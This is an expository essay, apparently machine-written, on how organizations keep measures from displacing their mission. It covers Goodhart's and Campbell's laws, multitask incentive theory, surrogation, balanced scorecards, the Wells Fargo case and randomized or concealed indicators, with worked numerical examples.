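# How Organizations Keep Measures from Displacing the Mission

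## How a measure comes to replace the mission

An organization's mission is the outcome it exists to bring about. Organizations measure their work because they usually cannot observe this outcome. A school should educate children and a police force should keep people safe, but the effects of education take decades to show, and safety has many causes besides policing. So managers count what they can, such as test scores or the share of crimes that detectives solve. A quantity that people record because they think it tracks the mission is called a measure, or an indicator.

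Over time a measure can take the mission's place. Teachers drill pupils on the items in the test, and detectives stop recording complaints they are unlikely to solve. Social scientists call this goal displacement, and procedures can cause it as easily as numbers can. To prevent it, some organizations track several indicators at once, or change or conceal the ones they have. Some use measures only to learn how the work is going and attach no reward to them. Others rely on reviewers whose judgment they trust, on program managers (technical experts on limited terms who choose, steer and stop projects), or on scheduled reviews of whether the work still serves the mission. Groups that research AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems act as their developers intend, especially need such remedies because much of what they can measure today is only a proxy for their safety goal.

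The remedies that could work depend on how the measure came to replace the mission. This can happen through incentives, the way people think about measures, or an institution's rules and careers, and all three often occur together.

### Incentives

The standard economic model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), in which an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Its first example is the debate over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test, and thought a fixed wage would do less damage.

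Holmstrom and Milgrom found conditions under which the opponents are right. In those cases, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for every other task that competes with it for the worker's time. At the extreme, the best contract is a flat wage, even when the employer has a good measure of one of the tasks.

They prove the extreme case with a home contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure care and attention to detail, and a job done with no care is worth nothing to her. The contractor divides his hours between speed and care, and he doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours. If she offers a bonus for punctuality, only hurrying earns him more, so he spends every hour on it and the job is worthless. If she penalizes punctuality instead, he spends all his time on care but works less in total. With a flat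 fee, he has no reason to prefer any particular division of his hours, so he divides them as she asks. The proof holds even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk, which matters because economists had mostly explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of uncertain pay.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first, which they state openly, is that people do some work without a bonus. Standard models of a single task could ignore this. The second is that the tasks compete. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach higher-order thinking, a reward for basic skills would become more attractive. They cite evidence that among electronics firms, the best predictor of an in-house sales force, rather than independent agents on commission, was how hard managers found it to measure each person's sales. This pattern does not test the mechanism itself.

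In the model, an employer who cannot measure a task can still encourage it by lowering the reward for tasks that compete with it for the worker's attention. She can also split the jobs, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones.

The contractor in this story is honest and only moves his hours. But a worker can also game a measure, which means knowingly raising it by means that do not serve the mission. Gaming was the main worry of Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programs. In a mid-1970s survey of American experience with such evaluations, he set out what people now call Campbell's law: "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..."

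Campbell counted that sentence as two laws, and his police example shows why. Some American police forces came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only after they had solved the case, which made the statistic inaccurate. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, so the measure corrupted the justice system as well.

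Campbell compared Chicago's vote count, which officials guarded with elaborate precautions, with its census, which they hardly guarded at all. People trusted the census more, and Campbell agreed with them. Votes had long decided jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for much. If he was right, whether a number can be trusted depends less on its safeguards than on what people use it to decide. A high-stakes measure is one on which pay, promotion, funding or public ranking depends. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines a much-cited later case, English hospitals under waiting-time targets. Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal and claimed his laws only for the United States, though he also cited Soviet nail factories, which made their largest nails when planners set targets by weight and their smallest when planners counted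 items.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, arrived at a similar law from a case that could have happened without anyone cheating. Around 1970, at the Bank of England, he helped to estimate how much money people would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, which it did in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the aggregate that the Bank preferred as its indicator, though it held for narrow money. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls noticing that in most developed countries, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the aggregate the central bank had chosen.

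Goodhart turned this into a joke at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. According to a bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, his paper on British monetary management was the first to mention the law. He reprinted the paper in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In his own encyclopedia entry, which a blog reproduced as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he writes that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The memoir has a blunter version without "tend to". The sentence most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement.

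Goodhart has called the law a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The cause of the breakdown in his own case is also disputed. Critics blamed lax monetary policy or a supply shock, while Goodhart blames the change of regime. Once free of the old limits, banks competed for deposits by offering much higher rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. On his account, the old statistics described how banks behaved under the old rules, and the banks changed their behavior in response to the new ones.

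The popular version leaves out his further point that the authority that sets a target often wants to report success, so it may overlook manipulation it can plainly see. A remedy that relies on that authority to prevent manipulation therefore has a weakness from the start.

To keep people from neglecting unrewarded work, a remedy has to change what an hour of that work earns compared with an hour of rewarded work. It can stop tying rewards to the measure, credit the neglected work, or make the measure so hard to target that trying isn't worth the effort. Measuring the same task more accurately does none of these things.

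### Cognition

A measure can replace the mission even when no reward or penalty depends on it and everyone is honest. Accounting researchers call this surrogation, which *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* (Black, Kirwan and colleagues, 2024) describes as treating measures as though they were the higher-order objectives they imperfectly represent. People do this sincerely, losing sight of the mission.

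One likely reason a measure replaces the mission is that the measure is concrete and the mission is abstract. Black and colleagues scanned people's brains while they read phrases of both kinds, and found that measures produced more activity in regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones. Greater brain activity and longer response times were also associated with less surrogation. This fits the idea that effortful thought protects people from surrogation, but the finding is a correlation, and we don't know from it whether a manager can prompt such thought.

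Gaming and surrogation can look identical from outside. The American bank Wells Fargo used cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, to measure long-term customer relationships. Under intense pressure to raise the figure, its staff opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes the case as a measure replacing a strategy. Employees who opened accounts without the customer's consent presumably knew that they were not building a relationship. The managers who kept pressing for more may have sincerely believed that the figure reflected real relationships, but the case doesn't show whether they did.

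Removing a bonus gives people who game a measure for the money a reason to stop, but people who have come to believe in the measure may keep pursuing it on a flat salary. A remedy for surrogation therefore has to remind people of the mission, and get them to treat the number as partial evidence about it, often enough that they don't go back to treating the number as the mission.

### Institutions

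The sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, and the process he described can happen without any numerical measure. A large office works only if its officials follow the rules reliably, so it trains them to do so and ties their careers to it. After enough years, an official follows a rule for its own sake, even in the unusual case where following it defeats its purpose. Merton's essay presents theory rather than measurements, but it explains why displacement can outlast the people who began it, which bonuses do not explain. A newcomer learns the rule as part of the job and may never hear what it was for.

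Hiring and promotion can have the same effect, even if nobody changes their behavior. An organization that picks people by their scores will fill up with people who score well, and if scores can rise without advancing the mission, some of those people will have been picked for that kind of score. Thomas and Uminsky point to American school districts that judged teachers by test results. Where one teacher had altered students' answers, the honest teacher who took the class the next year appeared to have made the scores fall and could lose her job. They report such cheating scandals in at least six states, but the cases don't show how often honest teachers were penalized as a result.

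Removing this year's bonus does little to fix either problem, because the rule is still in force and the people promoted for their scores are still in charge. A remedy requires someone with the power to change or drop the rule, and criteria other than the score for hiring and promotion.

### A researcher with thirty hours

A small example makes it possible to compare the remedies. A researcher has 30 hours a week and three tasks: producing results, checking them, and asking whether the problem is the right one. The output of each task is the square root of the hours she gives it, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the hour before. Mission value, counted week by week, is the sum of the three outputs:

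mission value = √(hours producing) + √(hours checking) + √(hours questioning)

Mission value is highest, at 3 × √10, or 9.49, when she spends ten hours on each task. Now suppose that her pay rises only with the number of results and that she otherwise has no preference about how to spend her time. Any bonus, however small, then leads her to spend all 30 hours producing results, and mission value falls 42%, to √30, or 5.48. Her output of results rises from 3.16 to 5.48, so a manager who sees only the results sees a gain of 73%.

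Moderate distortion does much less harm. If she gives 20 hours to producing and 5 to each of the other tasks, mission value is 8.94, about 6% below the best. A remedy that brings her only partway back from the extreme can therefore recover most of the loss.

Mission value can also fall to 5.48 without a bonus. A researcher on a flat salary who has come to believe that producing results is the whole job will also spend 30 hours producing them. The same drop can happen even if no researcher changes habits. Suppose one researcher splits her time evenly and another only produces results, so their average mission value is 7.48. A promotion committee that counts results prefers the second researcher, who scores 5.48 to the first's 3.16. If the first leaves and the committee replaces her with another pure producer, average mission value drops to 5.48.

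The example understates the damage in two ways. It adds outputs together, so unchecked results keep their full value; in a field where an unchecked result is worthless, the value would fall to zero, as with the contractor. It also counts each week separately, so a good choice of problem brings no benefit in later weeks, which probably undervalues the questioning. The example overstates the damage in another way, since most researchers care about the mission and would not abandon checking for a trivial bonus.

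The table lists each remedy with the routes it could plausibly block. The claims in the last column have yet to be tested against experiments and field evidence.

| Remedy | Route | What has to be true for it to work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several indicators | Incentives, cognition | Raising many numbers without serving the mission is harder than raising one, and people do not mistake a set of numbers for the mission |
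| Changing or concealing indicators | Incentives | People cannot profitably aim at a number they cannot predict |
| Measures for diagnosis only | Incentives | With no reward attached, hours stay where the mission needs them |
| Trusted reviewers | Incentives, institutions | Experts notice and credit work that no indicator records |
| Program managers with authority | Institutions | One informed person will stop work that scores well and serves nothing |
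| Scheduled mission reviews | Cognition, institutions | Asking about the mission on a fixed date brings it back to mind, and the reviewers can change what they find |

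## Using several indicators at once

A set of indicators can protect the mission in two ways. When each indicator covers a different task, people have a reason to do work that a single indicator would lead them to neglect. When several indicators cover the same task, their errors partly cancel, so the average follows the true value more closely than any one of them. A manager who wants both benefits may need a large set, because adding an indicator for a new task doesn't correct the errors in existing indicators.

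### Rewarding the neglected tasks

Suppose the manager of the researcher with 30 hours a week learns to count her checks as well as her results, and pays the same rate for each unit of output. She now spends 15 hours producing results, 15 checking them, and none asking whether the problem is the right one, because nobody has found a way to count that. Mission value rises from 5.48 to 2 × √15, or 7.75, which recovers a little more than half of the value lost under the single bonus. Equal rewards for all three tasks would restore the ideal split of ten hours each, but the problem arose mainly because the manager could not measure all three.

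The manager also has to decide how much to reward each indicator. If a unit of results earns twice the reward of a unit of checking, the researcher spends 24 hours producing and 6 checking, and mission value falls to 7.35. If it earns five times the reward, she spends just over an hour checking, and mission value falls to 6.45. Adding a second indicator therefore has little effect on how she spends her time if its reward is small.

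Some advocates also expect a set of indicators to be harder to game. Thomas and Uminsky, who recommend a "slate of metrics", quote a management writer's example of the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, mentoring and integrity. Padding billable hours would not improve a lawyer's rating for mentoring. However, the example includes no evidence of how the lawyers responded, and someone at the firm has to judge integrity because it can't be counted.

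### Averaging out the errors

Each indicator equals the thing it tracks plus an error. Suppose that an organization averages n indicators of the same thing, that each error has a variance of 1 (the average of its squared size), and that every pair of errors has a correlation of r. The sum of the errors has variance n + n(n − 1)r, which is 1 for each error and r for each ordered pair of them. Averaging divides this by n², which leaves:

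variance of the average = r + (1 − r)/n

More indicators shrink (1 − r)/n but leave r alone. The table shows how quickly the benefit runs out.

| Correlation between errors | 1 indicator | 2 indicators | 5 indicators | 10 indicators | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
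| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

If the errors of five indicators have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the indicators reduces the error variance only from 1 to 0.6, three times what it would be with independent errors. The typical size of the error (the square root of the variance) falls from 1 to 0.77. Adding an indicator of a different kind helps much more than adding another of the same kind. If a manager adds one whose error is independent of the other five and gives it half the total weight, the variance drops to 0.4, which is lower than any number of indicators of the original kind could achieve.

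The errors of several indicators are usually correlated because the indicators miss the same thing. Five multiple-choice tests of a pupil's English share an error, since none of them measures whether the pupil can write an essay.

Managers can't easily measure r, the correlation between the indicators' errors. An error is the gap between an indicator and the performance it is meant to measure, which nobody observes directly. When two indicators rise together, either the work has improved or both are wrong in the same way. Rewards can also raise r, because people look for actions that improve several numbers at once. A police officer who fails to record a complaint raises the clearance rate and lowers the recorded crime rate, so a force that rewards officers for both numbers gets less protection from the second than it might expect.

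### Errors that are occasionally enormous

Variance describes errors well when they follow a bell curve, where very large errors almost never occur. Some errors have a heavy tail, so enormous ones occasionally occur. A common kind of heavy tail follows a power law, in which an error twice as large might be only eight times rarer, however large the error already is.

Averaging works much less well against such errors. Suppose five indicators have independent errors, which is the most favorable case. If the errors follow a bell curve, one indicator has about a 1 in 740 chance of overstating the truth by more than three standard deviations, and the average of all five has about a 1 in 100 billion chance of overstating it by that much. With the power law just described, averaging five indicators makes a very large overstatement only about 25 times rarer, because one enormous error is enough to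 pull the average up. If the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, the formula no longer applies. Taking the median instead guards against one extreme value, but not against an error that all the indicators share.

Heavy-tailed errors matter most when an organization uses a score to select people or projects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how well a measure equal to the true goal plus an independent error correlates with that goal among the top scorers. With bell-curve errors, the correlation weakens very slowly as selection becomes stricter, so the measure stays useful for most purposes. With power-law errors whose tail is thicker than the goal's, a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from great merit. The correlation among the top scorers then becomes negative, and stricter selection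 makes things worse.

When errors have thick tails, how selective an organization can safely be depends on how closely its measure correlates with the goal. As a rough limit, an organization whose measure correlates with the goal at 0.9 should select no fewer than about the top half. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Sets of indicators rarely correlate that closely with the goal. Suppose the goal varies as much as each indicator's error does, and the errors correlate with one another at 0.5. The average of five indicators then correlates with the goal at only 0.79. A committee that promotes the top few percent on such an average is relying on the errors having thin tails, which it probably hasn't checked.

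### Turning many numbers into one bonus

An organization that ties pay to several indicators has to convert them into an amount of money. If it uses a fixed formula, the total becomes a single target again, and people pursue whichever points take the least effort. For this reason, Thomas and Uminsky warn against combining a set of metrics into one score. The organization can instead let supervisors weigh the indicators, or draw one at random so that nobody knows in advance which will count. Most of the field evidence concerns formulas and supervisors' judgment, and comes from companies that used a balanced scorecard.

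Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced the balanced scorecard in 1992. It usually has 15 to 20 measures covering finance, customers, internal processes, and innovation and learning. The scorecard conflicts with Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers. The economist Michael Jensen argued that it will fail as an incentive because it doesn't specify how to trade one objective against another, but he accepted that it could give managers useful information.

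Griffith and Neely (2008), in *Incentives and Managerial Experience in Multi-Task Teams*, tested the idea at a distributor of heating and plumbing products. Until August 2002, branches in two of its British divisions earned bonuses based only on branch profit. Senior managers worried that the bonuses led branches to compete for the same business and neglect customer loyalty. One division then switched to a scorecard of 17 measures, while the other kept the profit bonus.

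Under the scorecard, each branch received a green, amber or red grade on every measure, worth 3, 1.5 or 0 points, and the points added up to one total. An ordinary worker could earn at most £612 a year from the scorecard, about 5% of a typical salary. It cost about the same in total as the old scheme. Griffith and Neely paired each branch with the nearest branch in the other division, which served many of the same builders, and compared how the gap between them changed.

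Sales rose by an average of £4,538 a month more in the scorecard branches. Costs, chiefly transport and labor, rose at least as much, so trading profit did not improve. The case is valuable because profit is observable and close to the company's real aim, so the researchers could check whether better grades served that aim, and they found that on average they did not.

Interviews with 20 branch managers suggest one reason. One said that he knew which grades he "could influence easily", and that he acted on those and left the rest. The hardest things to measure also tended to drop out. The company had meant to measure personal development but did not collect adequate data on it, and in one month only 32% of employees answered the satisfaction survey.

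Branches that earned more of the points for non-financial measures also had higher profits, with a correlation of 0.66. To check whether this was only because good managers do well at everything, Griffith and Neely divided the branches by their profits before the scheme began. The pattern held both for branches that had been doing well and for those that had been doing badly. Branches with more experienced managers also responded better to the scheme. A report that a branch has kept 5% fewer customers than last year doesn't show which customers left or why, and an experienced manager is more likely to know how to find out.

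The study cannot show that the number of measures caused any of this, because the company also took away managers' discretion over bonuses and gave them much more information when it moved from one measure to many. The comparison with the other division captures the combined effect of all three changes.

### Letting supervisors set the weights

An organization can let supervisors decide how much each indicator counts instead of using a formula that gives people one total to pursue. In a 2003 paper, Ittner, Larcker and Meyer studied this approach over several years at an international retail bank. According to a summary by the accounting professor James R. Martin, the bank's bonus plan used a balanced scorecard but left the weights to supervisors' judgment. Supervisors considered factors outside the scorecard, ignored some of its measures, and changed the criteria from one period to the next.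 Employees complained of favoritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

The bank collected a broad set of indicators but based pay mostly on a narrower set. Supervisors gave more weight to financial measures than to non-financial ones, and more weight to measures with targets than to those without. They did not favor the non-financial measures that best predicted later financial results, although predicting future results is one of the main reasons to have such measures.

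One bank's experience may not be typical, but Albertsen and Lueg (2014) found similar problems when they reviewed research on scorecards tied to pay. Recurring problems included the weighting of indicators, subjectivity, and employees' lack of control over some indicators. Another was common-measure bias, evaluators' tendency to rely on the measures that all units share and neglect those specific to one unit. This bias works against the purpose of a broad set of indicators, since a unit's unusual work may appear only in its own measures.

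Evidence across companies is a little more favorable to using many measures. In *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms*, Ittner, Larcker and Randall (2003) found that firms using the balanced scorecard were more satisfied with their measurement systems, but its use had almost no association with economic performance. However, firms that made more use of a broad set of measures than others with similar strategies had higher stock returns. These are correlations, and successful firms may have more money to spend on measurement. If breadth helps, it may do so more by informing managers, who can read narrative reports beside the numbers, than by setting pay.

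### Several measures and surrogation

Using several indicators could also make people less likely to mistake a measure for the mission. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) builds on a theory by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick that people facing a hard question unknowingly answer an easier one. A manager who should ask whether customers are happy may instead ask whether the survey score is high. Choi and colleagues predicted that managers would do this less when their pay depended on several measures of a strategic goal than when it depended on only one. Two experiments supported the prediction.

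Tayler, who also worked on the experiments, offered an explanation with Harris in a 2019 article carried by the NZ Herald. They argued that people can replace a strategy with a metric only if they accept the substitution, at least subconsciously. When there are several metrics, it is clear that none captures the whole strategy, so people are more likely to reject the substitution.

The experiments compared one measure with several, but did not test whether the employer should tie pay to measures at all. Later work suggests that this choice matters too. *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) describes an experiment in which 80 online participants acted as managers, some on fixed pay and some on pay for performance. Those on performance pay showed more surrogation. The imaginary company's culture, controlling or flexible, made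 no significant difference, but with about 20 people in each of four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Removing the pay does not fully solve the problem either. *Surrogation* reports that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even when their pay did not depend on it. The experiments support using several measures to reduce surrogation, but they do not show that adding measures prevents it. They also leave open whether people who recognize each measure's limits serve the mission better. A manager might know that no single score is the same as happy customers and still spend all her time on the scores that affect her pay.

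### Wells Fargo after the scandal

Wells Fargo is a well-known case of a company that responded to a failed measure by adding others. The bank had been fixated for years on selling each customer more products. A review by the OCC, the federal agency that supervises national banks, describes a 2006 initiative called "Going for Gr-Eight", which aimed for an average of eight products per customer, twice as many as before. Well before the scandal became public, staff complained internally that people gamed the sales incentives. In September 2016 the bank paid $190 million to settle allegations that 5,300 employees had opened 2 million unauthorized accounts. The number of accounts was later raised to 3.5 million.

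Wells Fargo's old pay formula had long included customer service as well as sales, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo's new sales goals reward group performance*. The second measure gave little protection while managers pressed so hard for sales, just as a small bonus for checking barely changes how the researcher spends her week.

That September, Wells Fargo (2016) announced that it would end all product sales goals in retail banking from January 2017, but it dropped them early, in October, according to Banking Exchange. The new plan based performance on customer feedback, how much customers chose to use their accounts, and growth in their balances. It gave more weight to branch results than to individual results, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Wells Fargo's new bonuses*, and added closer oversight and periodic reviews to look for unintended behavior. Harris and Tayler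 write that by 2019 the bank was using at least a dozen metrics related to its customer focus.

It is much less clear whether the new measures worked. Harris and Tayler wrote that the changes "seem likely" to remind employees that metrics only represent the strategy, but they based this prediction on the steps the bank had taken, not on any measurement of how employees thought or behaved afterward. The bank's announcements also describe the plan, not its effects.

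Even a clear fall in unauthorized accounts would not show that using several indicators caused it. Ending the sales goals removed the reward for opening accounts nobody wanted, and this alone should have reduced them. Harris and Tayler treat loosening the link between metrics and pay as one remedy and using several metrics as another, and the bank adopted both within months. According to Wells Fargo's *Board Report*, the bank also replaced the leadership of its retail arm, dismissed five senior executives for cause, and began to centralize its control functions. Employees also knew by then that thousands of colleagues had lost their jobs over such accounts.

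To separate the effects of the two remedies, a bank would have to end sales goals in one group of branches, add measures in a second, do both in a third and neither in a fourth. Wells Fargo ended its sales goals throughout retail banking, so no branches kept them for comparison.

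## Changing or concealing the indicators

Wells Fargo replaced its indicators once, after a scandal. An organization can also change them routinely, or keep people from knowing which ones will count. It can rotate indicators on a published schedule, draw one at random once the work is done, or apply a fixed formula and keep the weights secret. It can also use an indicator openly until it stops being useful, then retire it.

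### Announced rotation and random draws

Suppose the researcher with 30 hours a week has a manager who can measure all three of her tasks but pays for only one of them each week. If the manager announces which one, the researcher spends all 30 hours on it. Mission value is then 5.48, no better than under a permanent bonus for results.

If the manager instead picks one of the three tasks at random to reward after the week is over, the employee's expected pay is proportional to the sum of the three outputs, which is the mission value. She therefore does best by spending ten hours on each task, which gives a mission value of 9.49. The manager gets the same behavior as from rewarding all three tasks but has to measure only one.

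The loss under an announced rotation depends on how long each task can wait. The example counts each week separately, so 30 hours of checking in one week are worth much less than ten hours in each of three weeks. If checks could wait three weeks without harm, the rotation would lose nothing, because every task would get the same 30 hours as under an even split.

How well secret weights work depends on what people guess they are. If the researcher thinks the manager will reward results with probability one half and each of the other two tasks with probability one quarter, she divides her hours in proportion to the squares of those probabilities, spending 20 hours on results and 5 on each of the others. If she is 80% sure that only results matter, secrecy achieves little.

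| What the manager does | Hours producing, checking, questioning | Mission value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards results only | 30, 0, 0 | 5.48 |
| Announces a weekly rotation | All 30 on the current task | 5.48 |
| Hides the weights; she guesses 80%, 10%, 10% | 29.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.74 |
| Draws at random, but can measure only results and checks | 15, 15, 0 | 7.75 |
| Hides the weights; she guesses 50%, 25%, 25% | 20, 5, 5 | 8.94 |
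| Draws one of three at random afterward | 10, 10, 10 | 9.49 |

A random draw can't reward a task that nobody knows how to measure. But a manager who assesses one task instead of three can spend three times as much on it, which might pay for an expert to judge whether the problem was worth working on. The draw also makes pay less accurate, because the researcher's pay depends on a single indicator, with all its error, instead of an average.

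The results also depend on diminishing returns in the rewarded outputs. Suppose instead that each indicator rises in proportion to hours. An even split then earns her ten units for certain, while spending all 30 hours on one task gives her a one-in-three chance of 30 units. Both average ten units, so she prefers the even split only if she dislikes risk. If risk doesn't matter to her, even a slight liking for one task would lead her to spend all her hours on it.

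### When uncertainty beats published rewards

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) builds a model around workers' dislike of risk. It extends Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to a worker who knows which of his two tasks he finds harder and an employer who doesn't. Each unit of effort on the harder task is λ times as burdensome to him, and the employer knows λ. She wants effort on both tasks, and she pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance.

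If an employer publishes the pay rates for two tasks, she can't ensure that a worker puts effort into both. If the tasks pay the same, he does only the one he finds easier. He would be willing to do both if the harder task paid more in proportion to its difficulty, but she doesn't know which task he finds harder. Offering a choice of two contracts doesn't help, because he will pick the one that pays extra for his easier task and do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of such contracts can get both workers who find the first task easier and workers who find the second easier to put effort into both.

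Now suppose that she commits to a coin toss. One task will earn the full rate β and the other a smaller rate, and he doesn't know which is which while he works. If he neglects a task, he risks finding that it was the one that paid, so he insures himself by balancing his effort. In the simplest version, the losing task earns nothing. As long as he works on both tasks, the gap between them is:

effort on easier task − effort on harder task = ln(λ) / (r × β)

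The parameter r measures how much he dislikes risk. If the harder task is 20% more burdensome for him and β is 1, he puts about 55% of his effort into the easier task when r is 4 and 71% when r is 1. When r is 0.4, he drops the harder task entirely, as he would if the rates were published.

The coin toss isn't always worth it, because the employer has to compensate the worker for the extra risk. Published rates work better if she knows which task he finds harder, since she can pay more for it. They also work better if he finds both tasks equally hard, if he barely minds risk, or if her need for balance is weaker than his preference between the tasks.

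If balance matters enough to the employer, the coin toss is the better choice when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when he strongly dislikes risk and the measures are precise. It is also better when the errors in the two measures are either small or closely correlated. When errors are correlated, averaging the indicators improves accuracy less, so the employer loses little by relying mainly on one. In extreme versions of these situations, she does almost as well as if she knew which task he found harder. The proofs cover only these extremes, but numerical results for less extreme cases support the same conclusion.

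Ederer and colleagues consider only pay that rises in a straight line with each measure. A more complicated published contract could in principle give the worker the same incentives at lower cost, though he might struggle to understand it.

The model is about neglected work, and uncertainty about the weights does much less to deter easy manipulation of a measure. *U.S. News* published the weights in its law school rankings, such as 25% for selectivity and 20% for placing graduates in jobs. Ederer and colleagues report that schools cut their full-time enrollment to raise median test scores and created make-work jobs for their own graduates. In 2010 the magazine signaled that it would no longer fully disclose its method. But a school that knows job placement counts still gains from a make-work job, whether the weight is 10% or 30%. To discourage this, the magazine would have to hide the indicators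 or check the schools' figures.

### Assessment that people cannot predict

Ederer and colleagues trace the idea of concealing indicators to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood made a similar case about English hospitals, which the government publicly rated with stars for meeting targets.

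According to *Targets, inspections, and transparency* (Bevan and Hood, 2004), in the first two years of the ratings, until about a week before publication, managers knew only that the ratings would reflect the government's stated priorities. Demands followed for full specifications before the start of each financial year. Bevan and Hood compared publishing them in advance to putting a sign on every speed camera that tells drivers when it is on and what speed triggers it.

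Their later article, *What's measured is what matters*, proposes that assessment should be "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time". Managers would know how the assessors choose what to examine, but would learn what they chose only afterward. A lottery works this way, since players know the rules but not which numbers will be drawn.

Bevan and Hood's most extreme example is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. An analysis of historical data found that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seemed able to stop killing when he had reason to think he was suspected. Bevan and Hood conclude that if he had known the monitoring threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it, while the system cast suspicion on many innocent doctors.

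They also recommend random visits to hospitals, partly because staff give inspectors information. They cite Ayres and Braithwaite's observation that nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia seldom complete an inspection without a useful tip from a staff member. A hospital that can prepare its figures for a known date would find it harder to prepare every employee for an unannounced visit.

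Bevan and Hood don't want everything to be random. In *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, they accept that announcing an inspection date makes an organization examine itself carefully beforehand, a benefit that would be lost if every inspection were a surprise. They also warn that managers who can't predict what the assessors will examine may become fatalistic and treat their ratings as a lottery instead of planning.

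Field evidence for rotating or randomizing indicators is thin. Bevan and Hood claim only that their proposals could plausibly reduce gaming, and Ederer and colleagues offer only proofs and calculations. A health service could test the idea by giving some hospitals a full specification of the indicators and telling others only that assessors will draw from the same list. It could then compare the two groups on outcomes that are not on the list.

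### Fairness and favoritism

People may reasonably feel it's unfair to judge them by criteria they couldn't see. Part of this complaint is about risk, which in the model the employer has to compensate workers for bearing. The rest is about not knowing what the employer wants. Students accept exams with unseen questions because they know the syllabus, everyone sits the same paper, and they can read the questions afterward. A manager can offer similar terms by publishing the full list of indicators and the odds of choosing each one, then showing everyone the result of the draw. Frequent draws for small amounts are also easier to accept than one draw that decides a promotion, because luck evens out over many draws.

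Secret weights offer none of these protections, and they make favoritism easy because a supervisor who chooses the criteria after seeing the work can choose the ones that make a friend look good. Employees complained of this at the retail bank that let supervisors decide how to weight the measures in its scorecard.

Ederer and colleagues find in a theoretical model that an employer who chooses the pay formula after seeing the results does at least as well as one who picks it by coin toss. She gains by paying the lower rate for whatever the worker did most of, so he expects to lose more pay by neglecting a task and balances his effort more evenly. But the employer in the model cares only about the work and her wage bill. A real supervisor may have favorites, so a draw that employees can watch seems safer, even if the supervisor's choice would give slightly stronger incentives.

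### Letting managers change their own measures

Random draws and secret weights address incentives, but a manager who sincerely mistakes a measure for the strategy would presumably make the same mistake with a randomly chosen measure. One experiment suggests that changing measures can also help with this problem if the managers choose the changes themselves.

*Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (Mandy Cheng, Linda Chang and Kelly Wang, *The Accounting Review*, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants made decisions about investing in product innovation. Its 2 × 2 design varied whether the performance measurement system was flexible and how quickly the business environment changed. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment changed more quickly and choosing one investment option meant giving up another.

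In an interview with UNSW BusinessThink, *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making*, the researchers explained that a flexible system lets managers adapt their measures as needs change. They gave the example of a car company that measures innovation by the number of new features in each model. If its managers notice that customers now want better after-sales service, a flexible system lets them add a measure for it. The researchers think this works because inviting managers to ask whether a measure is still appropriate reminds them that the measure and the strategy are different things.

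If this is right, asking managers whether their measures still fit matters more than giving them a new measure, and an organization could get much of the benefit by asking regularly. But the result comes from one experiment and applies under particular conditions, so it gives little reason to expect a benefit in a stable business.

Flexibility also has a drawback when pay depends on the measures, because managers who can change them can choose easy ones. *What's measured is what matters* cites a claim that this happened with some of the British government's public spending targets after 1998, when people negotiated undemanding ones. Letting managers revise measures to reduce surrogation can therefore make gaming easier, unless they revise only the measures they learn from and someone else sets the ones that decide their pay.

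### Retiring a worn-out benchmark

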